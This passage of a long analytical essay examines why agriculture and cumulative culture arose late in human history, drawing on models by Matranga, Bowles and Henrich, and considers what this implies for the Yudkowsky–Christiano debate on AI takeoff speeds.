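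The tropics pose a more general difficulty. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, Matranga (2024) asks why nobody farmed near the equator during the ice age, even though people had lived there for tens of thousands of years in a climate similar to today's. A possible reply is that rainfall there was erratic at the time, and some records show this. This reply is weaker than the one for Europe or the Near East, because nobody has found a tropical record as detailed as Greenland's ice.

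### Stronger seasons

The economist Matranga thinks a different change in the climate led to farming. How much summers differ from winters depends on Earth's tilt and the shape and timing of its orbit, which all vary slowly. About 22,000 years ago the seasons were mild. By 12,000 years ago the contrast in sunlight between summer and winter in the northern hemisphere was greater than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. In much of the temperate zone, food became abundant in summer and scarce in winter. Closer to the equator, the contrast was between wet and dry months.

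People can deal with a lean season by moving to where food is or by storing it, and it is hard to carry a granary. A small model shows when storing wins. A band has a hill that yields 1 + σ units of food in summer and 1 − σ in winter, and a valley that yields nothing in summer but 1 − σ + γ in winter. Here σ measures how strong the seasons are and γ how much the band gains by moving down for the winter. If the band stays on the hill and stores its surplus, it eats 1 unit in each season. The model gives the band a logarithmic utility, which makes a hungry season hurt more than an equally large surplus helps. On that assumption it does better to settle when

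(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1

If γ = 0.1 and the seasons are mild (σ = 0.2), a moving band eats 1.2 units in one season and 0.9 in the next. The product is 1.08, more than the 1 it would get by settling and eating 1 unit each season, so it keeps moving. If σ = 0.5, it eats 1.5 units and then 0.6, and the product is only 0.9. The band then prefers to settle, even though its total for the year falls from 2.1 units to 2. Once people live beside a store of seeds, farming is a much smaller step.

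This would explain why people accepted a life that left them shorter. If it is right, farmers' bones should also show fewer signs of temporary starvation. When a child starves for a time and then recovers, the growth spurt can leave a line across the long bones. Matranga cites skeletons from the central Ohio Valley, where hunter-gatherers averaged 165 centimetres in height and eleven such lines each. The farmers who followed them were about three centimetres shorter and had four. In five of seven such comparisons from different places, the number of lines fell markedly after the change to farming.

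The archaeological sequences agree with the theory fairly well. Matranga checked four predictions in each of seven regions: that the seasons had become stronger, that people settled before they farmed, that they stored food intensively only after settling, and that they stored it before they farmed. The evidence supported 22 of the 28 predictions. The main exceptions were Mexico and eastern North America, where people cultivated plants before they settled. Places where the temperature gap between summer and winter was 8°C larger also took up farming 1,000 to 1,500 years earlier. The statistics for the spread of farming draw on hundreds of sites, but those for its invention depend on only seven events, and any theory with a few adjustable parts can be made to fit so few quite well.

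### Whether farming was worth the work

Neither version of the climate explanation requires early farming to have been a better way to get food, and it probably wasn't. *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (Bowles, 2011) compares how many kilocalories people got from an hour of farming and an hour of foraging. The farming estimate uses data from recent farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land, and accounts for time spent threshing and grinding, grain lost in storage and seed kept for planting. Farmers got 1,041 kilocalories an hour, while foragers got 1,662, about 60% more.

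The comparison is rough because it covers only five forager populations, which differ greatly, and one of Bowles's two statistical tests fell just short of the usual standard. But most of the known biases favour the farmers, who had metal tools and crops that thousands of years of selection had improved, whereas recent foragers mostly live on land nobody else wanted. Bowles also raised the farming figures by about 8% to allow for the greater supply of land in early times. "When you add it all up, it was not a bargain," he told a reporter for WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013).

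These are averages, and a little farming may well have been worthwhile. A family that plants one good patch gives up only its least rewarding foraging, such as collecting tiny seeds. As it farms more, it has to use worse or more distant land and give up better wild foods. Many people should therefore have farmed a little, and few should have done nothing else. But among 870 small-scale societies that ethnographers described, mostly in the twentieth century, Bowles and Choi found that some 23% got at most 15% of their food from farming and herding, another 23% got at least 85% of it that way, and only 21% were near the middle.

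One proposed explanation for the split is property rights. Hunter-gatherers usually share large finds of food with everyone in camp. That works well for a giraffe, but it discourages people from growing grain. About half a century ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice. Others in the group harvested it, and the two men felt bound to share what they had, so they gave up farming.

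A new rule of ownership is also hard to introduce alone, because defending a field brings only quarrels unless most of the neighbours respect the claim. In Bowles and Choi's model, private property takes hold only if enough people happen to adopt it at the same time, which is much less likely in a large group. Suppose each person has a one-in-ten chance of trying the new rule in a given year and half the group must try it together. This would happen by chance about once in 600 years in a group of ten, and practically never in a group of a hundred. Bowles and Choi suggest that larger villages must have agreed on the change in their meetings.

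Once people owned things, farming had an advantage apart from calories. People who farmed had less to fight about, because it is easier to say who owns a field or a goat than who owns a wild herd. Bowles and Choi suppose that the steadier Holocene climate let more groups settle, that settled people came to own houses and stores, and that some of them then applied the same ownership rules to crops. Huaca Prieta, on the Peruvian coast, fits this order, since people there fished with nets and floats, which families probably owned, before they relied on crops.

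Other work supports the view that farming did not have to raise output. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* reported on a separate model with that result, and *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* proposes that farming spread where it helped large groups avoid disputes over food. The property explanation is harder to check than the others because ownership leaves few remains. Houses with private storerooms suggest ownership, but most known examples are in Southwest Asia, where archaeologists have dug the most.

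Once a few groups had taken up farming, it could spread even if it gave a poor return for the work. Mothers who no longer had to carry small children from camp to camp could have babies closer together. Bowles adds that farmers had stores worth stealing, which gave them a reason to arm themselves, and that they were numerous enough to push their neighbours out.

### Ohalo II, the earlier warm period and the people who never farmed

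Of these causes, only a worldwide change in climate fits the timing by itself. It affected people who had no contact with one another, and it came shortly before the first of them began to farm. But three sets of facts show that other things must also have mattered.

People camped at Ohalo II about 23,000 years ago, near the coldest part of the ice age, when seasons were mild. Bowles and Choi believe that people there gathered wild cereals and also cultivated them for a while, using stone tools to harvest and grind them. If they did, farming was at least possible in the ice age. But the attempt didn't last, and archaeologists have searched the area well without finding anything comparable from the next 8,000 years.

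The claim is uncertain because sowing is hard to tell from gathering when the plants are still wild. Richerson and colleagues treated the site simply as evidence that ice-age people ate a lot of plants. If the cultivation was real, it is strongest as evidence against the explanations that modern minds evolved late or that people lacked the knowledge to farm, because these people had both the idea and the tools more than 10,000 years before farming became established. It is weaker evidence against a climate explanation in which ice-age farming could start but could not survive a run of bad decades.

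The earlier warm period is a more serious objection. From about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago the ice retreated much as it has in the Holocene, but nobody is known to have farmed. Low carbon dioxide does not explain this, since the level was higher than at the start of the Holocene and stayed steady for about 20,000 years. Matranga's explanation based on seasons does not account for it either. The comparison covers only the past 50,000 years, and Earth's orbit gave the northern hemisphere even stronger seasons about 127,000 years ago than it did 12,000 years ago.

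In 2001, Richerson and colleagues gave two reasons why farming did not begin in the earlier warm period. The first was that people did not yet behave in modern ways. Early African pigments and skulls have since made that less convincing, but it may still be partly right. The second was that the warmth was a short peak rather than a long, steady plateau. Of the records they had, Antarctic ice supported this and some sea and land records showed a very unsteady climate, but others indicated about 10,000 stable years.

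Chance may also explain why farming did not begin 125,000 years ago. New starts are rare even in good conditions. Bowles and Choi put the number of separate human groups at the end of the ice age in the tens of thousands, and at most a dozen or so started farming independently. Nobody knows how many people lived 125,000 years ago, but they had settled much less of the world. If there were a tenth as many groups, and each was as likely to start farming as a Holocene group, one would expect about one independent start instead of ten, and the chance of none would be more than a third. Any attempt that soon failed, as at Ohalo II, might have left no trace.

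Some people did not farm in the Holocene until outsiders arrived. Captain Cook, sailing past the northern tip of Australia in 1770, thought it strange that nobody there grew the crops of nearby New Guinea. Much of Australia was suitable for farming, and its people had long borrowed tools and techniques from farmers to the north. Bowles and Choi attribute the absence of farming to a lack of private property. That cannot be the reason in California, where people owned stored food, boats and bead money but still lived on acorns and fish. They may not have farmed because the wild food was too good to give up.

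Matranga attributes the lack of farming in southern Australia to seasons that did not strengthen in the far south as they did in the north. This seems reasonable for the lands below about 30 degrees south, but the coast Cook saw was only 11 degrees from the equator and had a long dry season every year. In Japan, the Jōmon people lived in villages and made large amounts of pottery by 11,000 years ago, yet serious farming arrived only with rice from the mainland about 2,500 years ago. Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was compulsory in the long run. That may be true, but Europeans took over Australia and California before it could be tested there.

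In the most plausible account, people were mentally capable of farming well before the Holocene, but could not stay in one place and count on next year's harvest until the ice age ended. How soon a group farmed after that depended on its wild foods, its plants, its rules about sharing and a fair amount of luck. Archaeologists still dispute how much each cause mattered, and whether the change in climate mainly affected the crops or people's willingness to settle.

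### What the delay measures

On this account, farming wasn't worthwhile for most of the time between the first modern minds and the first farms. That delay is therefore little evidence of how fast intelligent people could act once it was.

Low returns from farming affect the argument in the same way as bad weather. If foragers could get 60% more food from an hour's work than farmers, they were making a reasonable choice, not failing to think of farming or to carry it out. Cleverer people in their position might well have chosen the same. So a forecaster can't treat the delay reading's 90,000 years as the time human-level intelligence needs to produce a large effect.

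A better measure of human speed would start when the climate settled. In the fastest region, people went from foraging to farming villages in about 4,000 years, and in eastern North America the first domesticated crops appeared more than 6,000 years into the Holocene. Those delays are still long, partly because of things that would slow any group of people, such as learning to live on new foods and agreeing on who owned what.

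The long delay before farming still shows that human-level minds can have little effect on the world for a very long time if their surroundings give them no opportunity to do more. Ice-age people were intelligent but could do nothing about the climate. Anyone who expects a similar delay with AI has to identify a missing condition other than a reliable growing season, which is a poor candidate, and explain why AI could not do without it.

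## How knowledge builds up across generations

The ice-age climate may explain why nobody farmed. But tools, clothes and weapons also improved very slowly then, and a steadier growing season would not obviously have sped that up. Part of the reason may be how people pass on what they know.

Hunter-gatherers in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, points out that small mistakes in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could ruin the arrow. A very clever person who had never seen one would probably not work out the whole procedure in a lifetime, especially while also discovering what was safe to eat and how to keep warm.

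Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, compared people with simple learning programs in a computer task. Reasoning helped people a good deal, but groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated individual could in the same time. An intelligent person can improve on existing knowledge, but the improvement does little for later generations unless somebody learns it. Cumulative culture therefore depends on how accurately people copy one another and, more controversially, on the size of the population.

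### How accurately people copy

Suppose one person teaches a skill to one pupil, who teaches it to another, and each pupil learns it correctly with probability *p*. The skill reaches the first pupil with probability *p*, the second with probability *p*², and so on. Counting the person who started, the average number of people who hold the skill before it disappears is

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

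Suppose a skill passes from one teacher to one pupil at a time. If pupils succeed in learning it 90% of the time, it lasts for 10 people on average. At 95% it lasts for 20, and at 99% for 100. With 25 years between teacher and pupil, that is 250, 500 or 2,500 years. Halving the failure rate doubles how long the skill lasts.

Long procedures are the most vulnerable to errors. If a pupil has a 95% chance of getting each of the arrow's 14 steps right, the chance of getting them all right is only 49%, and a chain in which each person teaches one other lasts for about two people on average. At 99% a step, it lasts for between seven and eight. Most skills have more than one learner, which makes them safer, but even if everyone who has a skill teaches two others, it can last indefinitely only when pupils succeed more than half the time.

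In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated what happens when people can improve and combine skills. Each simulated group started with two of the ten simple skills its members could invent from scratch. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented another simple skill, combined two it had, modified one or lost one. Groups tended to lose their less useful skills first. Lewis and Laland varied how often each event happened, with a higher rate of loss representing less accurate copying. They scored each group on the number, complexity and usefulness of its skills.

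The rate of loss accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores, the rate of combination for 30%, and the rate of modification for about 10%. (Each was calculated separately, so the percentages do not add up to 100.) Invention from scratch had no detectable effect. Culture built up only if losses made up no more than half of all events, and it built up much more when losses fell from 50% to 40%.

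Some of this follows from how the simulation works. A loss removes one skill and every other event adds one, so a group that loses skills more than half the time will eventually run out. Nobody in the simulation could invent a complex skill in a single step, so inventors had little chance to affect the outcome. But Lewis and Laland also let the four rates vary independently, and loss still had the largest effect. They acknowledge that nobody had measured how accurately any species copies, so the simulation cannot show which side of the threshold early humans were on.

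A simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* let brain size and ways of learning evolve. In the simulation, culture accumulated under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than about 85% accurate, provided that most individuals already learned from others. If most began by learning alone, copying had to be almost perfect. Social learning was deliberately made hard to evolve, so these figures are probably too high. Even so, a threshold of this kind is one proposed reason why other apes have local traditions but hardly build on them.

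People have also become better at passing on knowledge, according to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*. In many hunter-gatherer societies, children learn mostly by watching adults, who may slow down so the children can follow. Many herding societies teach more deliberately, and compulsory schooling came with the industrial revolution. Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that teaching helps knowledge build up. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which people made paper aeroplanes, baskets or hand-axes and passed them on to the next participants. The products were more likely to improve when people could teach or talk to one another.

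Successful copying does not guarantee improvement, however. In an experiment reported in *When the City Speaks*, people gave one another directions through two different street layouts. They picked up the wording of the directions they received and kept using it even in the other layout, but the wording did not become steadily more specific to either layout as it passed from one participant to the next.

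### How many people it takes to keep a skill

In Henrich's model, a group can improve a skill even though most of its members copy it badly. In each generation, *N* people try to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. A learner's most likely result falls short of that person's skill by α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. Learners also misunderstand different things, experiment or get lucky, so their results vary, with a spread of β. A few end up more skilled than the person they copied.

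Henrich assumes that people's skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The mean of this curve lies 0.577β above its peak, and the best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the mean. By copying the best person, the group therefore aims β ln *N* above its present average, and its members then fall short of that target by an average of α − 0.577β. The average skill *z* changes in each generation by

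Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The group keeps the skill if this is at least zero, which requires a population of at least

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The table gives the population needed for skills of different difficulty and shows what would happen to each in a group with 800 learners.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
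| 5 | about 80 | gain of 2.3β |
| 7 | about 620 | gain of 0.3β |
| 9 | about 4,550 | loss of 1.7β |
| 11 | about 33,600 | loss of 3.7β |

A slightly harder skill needs a much larger population. Each extra person helps less than the last, because doubling the population adds the same 0.69β whether it starts at 100 or at a million. Variation among learners also helps, since β, which reflects that variation, has a positive sign. If everyone fell short by the same amount, nobody would ever do better than the person they copied.

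### The Tasmanian toolkit

Henrich built this model to explain the simple technology of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People 200 kilometres away on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

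Henrich argues that Tasmanians had lost some of these skills. Their ancestors had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At one site, stone tools outnumbered bone ones by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared a little earlier, and Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish.

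Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. Men and women did different work, so Henrich halves that number, then leaves out children and older people, who seldom learn new skills, to get about 800 potential learners. In the model, a group of that size keeps a skill with a difficulty of 7 but gradually loses one with a difficulty of 9. This fits what happened in Tasmania, where stone tools got somewhat better while some harder crafts disappeared.

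Cold weather does not easily explain why the Tasmanians had so few tools. Tierra del Fuego is colder, but its people had bows, harpoons, nets and sewn clothes. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off the warm north coast of Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest equipment for getting food. The economist Michael Kremer also used Tasmania in a comparison of isolated regions.

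But nobody has measured α or β for making a boomerang or a bone needle, so the figure of 800 is only an illustration. Some of the evidence for lost skills is also in doubt. The early fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that the Tasmanians would still have lacked techniques their neighbours had.

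A more serious objection comes from a later review of the archaeology, cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. The review found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. If that is right, they lost the easier skills and kept or developed harder ones, the opposite of what the model predicts.

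### Group size in the laboratory

Researchers can vary group size in an experiment while keeping other conditions much the same. Maxime Derex and colleagues did this in 2013 with 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that each student watched a short video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried 15 times to draw one in a computer game. The net was more complex. Larger groups improved their designs more often, and good designs spread quickly because members copied whatever worked, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*.

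Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, disagreed and reported that by the last round everyone was drawing only arrowheads in eight groups of two people, five groups of four, two groups of eight and one group of sixteen.

Simple probability explains most of this difference. Derex and colleagues estimated that a player acting alone would have an 80% chance of settling for the arrowhead. Two players would both settle for it 64% of the time, but sixteen would all settle for it only about 3% of the time. The results were close to these predictions. Individual players were also more likely to draw nets in larger groups, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

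The experiment gives good evidence that a larger group is less likely to lose a difficult skill, because one skilled member is enough to preserve it. It gives little evidence that being in a larger group made each member more skilful, as happens in Henrich's model.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one in which each new participant learned a complex task, such as tying knots, from either one earlier participant or five. Those with five did markedly better. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with paper planes, in which later planes flew further when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when each saw two or four, possibly because participants could not remember that many designs well enough to copy the best. Making a paper plane also differs from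 most of the skills Henrich had in mind, because the maker can learn a lot by throwing the plane.

### The argument over population size

In 2009, Powell, Shennan and Thomas adapted Henrich's model to explain why ornaments, bone tools and other signs of modern behaviour became common at different times in different regions. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues summarize the adapted model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), before rejecting both it and Henrich's. In the adapted model, children first learn from a parent and may then switch to someone else, and more skilled people attract more learners. Population size matters in much the same way as in Henrich's model. This would fit the uneven African record that Scerri and Will described, in which innovations came and went without any sign of a change in cognition.

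Vaesen and colleagues object that the result depends on whom people copy. Simulations show no link between population size and skill if everyone learns only from a parent or copies whatever is most common. If people copy at random, the link appears only for some population sizes. Studies of small societies suggest that parents do most of the teaching. A group that loses its best craftsmen can also practise more, trade, or accept a poorer catch instead of abandoning its nets for something simpler.

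Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that Henrich's original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. Let *q* be the share of learning in which people copy the most skilled person. The equation becomes

Δ*z* = *q*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)]

A small *q* slows improvement, but the population needed stays the same unless *q* is exactly zero. Henrich and colleagues say the studies Vaesen cited actually describe children who learn from their parents first and later copy someone better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters.

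The equation assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, the next generation's best performer will usually be someone who copied this generation's best, so mainly those people count towards *N*. If *q* is one in five, a skill of difficulty 7 would need up to about 3,100 people instead of 620. The population effect would remain, but small groups would have more trouble keeping difficult skills than Henrich's equation implies.

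Comparisons of real toolkits give mixed support to the hypothesis that larger populations develop more complex tools. Among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger populations had larger and more complex toolkits, according to *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food predicts the toolkit better than population density does. *Expanding the causal menu* cites a count in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the population hypothesis.

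Henrich and colleagues reply that such tests count the people in a named group, when they should count everyone who shares information, including neighbours. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody knows how many people shared information in most past societies. *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (Baldini, 2013) showed mathematically that if each person learns from a realistically small number of people, that number and the accuracy of copying usually matter more than the total population.

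Contact between groups may have mattered more than population size. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* simulated central African hunter-gatherers over the past 120,000 years. When conditions were harsh in the simulation, the population shrank, groups had less contact, and culture stopped developing. But groups could still keep useful skills if they learned them from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them at home.

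Farming may have taken so long to begin partly because people lived in small, scattered groups that could not easily learn from one another. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about climate, and it has more to do with contact between groups than with total population.

### What changes for software

When developers copy a trained AI model exactly, *p* is 1 and α and β are both zero, so the chain of copies has no expected end and no population is too small to maintain it. A single stored copy preserves the whole model, as long as somebody still has the hardware to run it. Software therefore need not suffer the kind of loss Henrich described in Tasmania.

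With α and β at zero, however, the average skill does not change. Human copying produces improvements because people make many different errors when they copy, and others then copy the best results. A thousand exact copies of a model contain no more knowledge than one. The copies can still work on different problems and try different answers, and developers can use the best answers to train the next model, but that takes further work after the copying.

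Copying a trained model also avoids the years of education that every person needs, which increase as there is more to learn. But developers often repeat much of the training when they build the next model, and the new model is not an exact copy of the old one, so it can be worse at some tasks.

The written record gives models a head start that early humans lacked, but it leaves out much of what skilled people know. A written account of how to make a Fuegian arrow might list all 14 steps without conveying how straight wood feels in the hand. An AI that needed such skills would have to learn them from recordings, practice or people, which would bring back some of the delays that people face.

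Exact copying has its own drawbacks. Every copy of a model inherits its faults, whereas a craftsman's bad habit reaches only those who learn from him. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that precise imitation works well in an unchanging world but is fragile in a changing one, where combining copying with trial and error may work better. In Lewis and Laland's simulations, groups that often modified skills but seldom lost any ended up with many poor skills as well as good ones.

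Lack of variety may be a larger problem. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, large populations divided into partly connected groups produced complex inventions most readily. Partial connection can let groups follow different ideas for a while. If copies of a few models did most of the world's AI work, there could be an enormous number of them and they might still explore relatively few approaches.

Lewis and Laland found that combining existing skills contributed more than inventing new ones from scratch. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, since ten ideas make 45 pairs and a thousand make almost 500,000. A model trained on much of the written record has far more to combine than any one person, but someone still has to find out which combinations work. Testing a mathematical proof may take only computation, while testing a new crop takes at least a growing season.

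## Whether the step from apes to humans was a sudden jump

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff starts from how small the biological difference between humans and other apes is.

A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The two lineages separated about seven million years ago, which by evolutionary standards left little time for natural selection to redesign the brain. Yet people have built nuclear reactors and gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. If a modest change in a brain's size or design could produce such a large difference in ability, a similar change in an AI might do the same.

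### A small change with a large effect

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky doubts that brain size alone explains the difference between apes and humans. He thinks evolution would have produced humans much sooner if it could have done so just by making the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, four times as large. He attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways for a brain to process information.

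He also sees no sign that progress became harder as brains improved. Each improvement does not seem to have taken ten times as long as the one before, though he admits that this is hard to quantify. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, keeping useful mutations without foresight. He argues that if such a crude process got large returns from changing brains, researchers who understand what they are changing should get larger ones, especially once AI systems can do the research on themselves.

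Selection need not have grown stronger to produce this pace. In an earlier piece, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggested that one improvement made a second possible, which led to a third, so that evolution's steady search produced what looks like a leap. He acknowledged that he had only one example and that evolution works very differently from human thought.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued about the comparison online. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to have large effects before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron releases *k* new ones on average. After 10,000 rounds, a million neutrons become about 45 if *k* is 0.999 and about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001, even though the two reactors could be almost identical in design.

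Nobody has shown that intelligence has a threshold like this. The copying of skills may well have one, but the human leap would then have depended on groups whose members learned from one another, and a single brain could not have crossed the threshold.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano had given his main reply in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which argues that a chimpanzee's success depends very little on skill at science or at building on other animals' inventions. Evolution could therefore go millions of years without making simple changes that would have improved those skills. When circumstances changed and the skills became useful, selection could favour them quickly. Even then, passing on knowledge mostly benefited the group, while selection acts mainly on individuals. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, so we should expect them to make such changes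 as soon as they can.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares human evolution to a company that designs better and better products for years but has no sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Most companies would never see such a jump, because they would have hired salespeople at the start.

Christiano also argued that his explanation limits how much we can learn from the human case. Let *q* be the probability, judged in advance, that a change in selection would produce a jump like ours even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. The probability of the jump is then at least *q* if intelligence normally improves smoothly, and at most 1 if it comes in leaps. So observing the jump can multiply the odds in favour of leaps by at most 1/*q*. Someone who starts 10% confident in leaps and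 sets *q* at one half should end up at most about 18% confident. If they set *q* at one tenth, the limit is about 53%.

Yudkowsky would set *q* low, because he thinks theories devised to explain away an awkward case often deserve little credence. His main answer is that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for, because brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people were also good enough for metallurgy and nuclear physics. So a fairly small genetic change can add ability in many fields at once, and AI developers might come across something equivalent.

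This shows that such a design exists, but it doesn't rule out useful designs just short of it. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly the same as human-level AI), from the research group AI Impacts, suggests that breeding apes for human-like success might have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat worse versions of human abilities. Living chimpanzees can't settle this, because nobody bred them for that purpose.

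*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* defends the jump in another way. Evolution moves in small steps, so if ability rose suddenly, some small steps must bring large gains. AI developers who always take the step that helps most would be more likely to find such steps than evolution, which was selecting for other things. A commenter replied that selection for intelligence may have begun very late and progressed steadily from then on. In that case, the rise was fast only compared with the rest of evolution.

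### Whether developers would overlook something simple

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He reduced it to two claims: that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He gave the first a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If the claims are independent, there is a 15% chance that both are true.

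One commenter concluded that Ngo should be about 85% confident in Yudkowsky's argument. Ngo disagreed, saying that the discussion had by then narrowed so far that it left out most of what matters, and that he had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Ngo also considered why chimpanzees lack language, teaching and good imitation, even though their memory and social skills are fairly strong. He gave a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour these cultural skills. He gave 40% to the explanation that they are of little use to an animal whose other abilities are well below ours, and 15% to the explanation that they are too complex for such an animal to evolve. Either of the last two explanations would make a fast takeoff more likely, because AI could also make large gains quickly once its other abilities were good enough.

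He doubted that developers would do much better than evolution at noticing what they had missed. He asked whether anyone studying chimpanzees would have predicted the enormous benefits of cultural learning before any example existed. AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*. Computing power also kept getting cheaper, so if a neglected idea works better with more computing power, discovering it late brings a larger jump than discovering it early would have.

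Developers may not get what they select for, either. They understand little of what training does inside a neural network, and they might reward tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over to other tasks. Still, Ngo gave one good reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in animals. An AI that does only parts of a job well can be valuable because people can do the rest, whereas a wild animal has to manage everything for itself.

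Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, objected that Ngo had misread the argument as a claim that evolution is stupid. Shah said the argument depends on what evolution selects for. He compared it to a physics student who needs abstract algebra for one project and learns it fast because they already know so much physics. The student's algebra improves suddenly, but nobody would call it an oversight that they hadn't learned it earlier. Similarly, a monkey with slightly better cultural skills might have no more children than its neighbours, in which case evolution would not select for those skills. Developers judge systems by their usefulness, so they would notice such an improvement even if they were no cleverer than evolution.

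Ngo replied that culture is eventually very good for survival, so one can equally say that evolution selected for the right thing, but badly. He proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than humans' had been, while Ngo was slightly inclined to disagree.

Shah's point is persuasive where customers will pay for a partial skill. People will buy a program that translates most sentences correctly, which gives its developers a reason to improve it. But if an ability is useless until it is almost complete, developers have no reason to favour its early stages, just as natural selection would not favour them, and the ability could still appear suddenly.

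### Apes and children on the same tests

Christiano and Yudkowsky both think the human advantage lies in the individual brain, at least to begin with. AI Impacts questions this, since people may owe their success to sharing knowledge in groups, using inventions such as language. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the main mental difference between humans and other apes is a set of social skills that appear early in childhood and let people learn from others, and other abilities then develop from what they learn.

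Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the cultural hypothesis against the simpler idea that humans have more general intelligence than apes. Greater general intelligence should put young children ahead of apes on every kind of problem, while the cultural hypothesis predicts that they will be ahead mainly on social ones.

The team gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who had not yet learned to read or gone to school. *The lemur baseline*, a later study that used the same set of tests, lists 16 tasks. Ten are about the physical world and include tracking a hidden object, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that will work. Six are social and include copying a solution, following a pointing finger and judging what another individual has in mind.

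The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better than both kinds of ape on the social ones. In one task, food was inside a tube. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes apes biting the tube and trying to break it, while children opened it the way the experimenter had shown them.

The equal physical scores are less informative than they look, because the researchers deliberately chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average. The experiment therefore shows that children's social skills are already well ahead of chimpanzees'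 at an age when their physical skills are not. Adults would do far better than chimpanzees on both kinds of task, and the experiment can't show how much of that advantage comes from culture and how much from a larger brain that is still maturing in toddlers.

The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because a human gave the demonstrations and cues. It is unclear how well the battery measures general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's. The monkeys' scores were largely similar to the apes'. Monkeys and apes may have similar minds, but the tests may instead be too easy or too coarse to separate them.

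The experiment supports the view that early social learning sets humans apart from other apes. This in turn supports the argument that AI can't repeat the human leap, because it already has human writing to learn from.

General reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have appeared in the same species at about the same time, which is an odd coincidence if culture explains everything. Individual scientists and inventors have also made contributions far out of proportion to their numbers, though all had first learned from others. AI Impacts would take the argument from brains more seriously if someone showed that individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, and that this explains our success better than sharing ideas does.

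### Learning that dies with the learner
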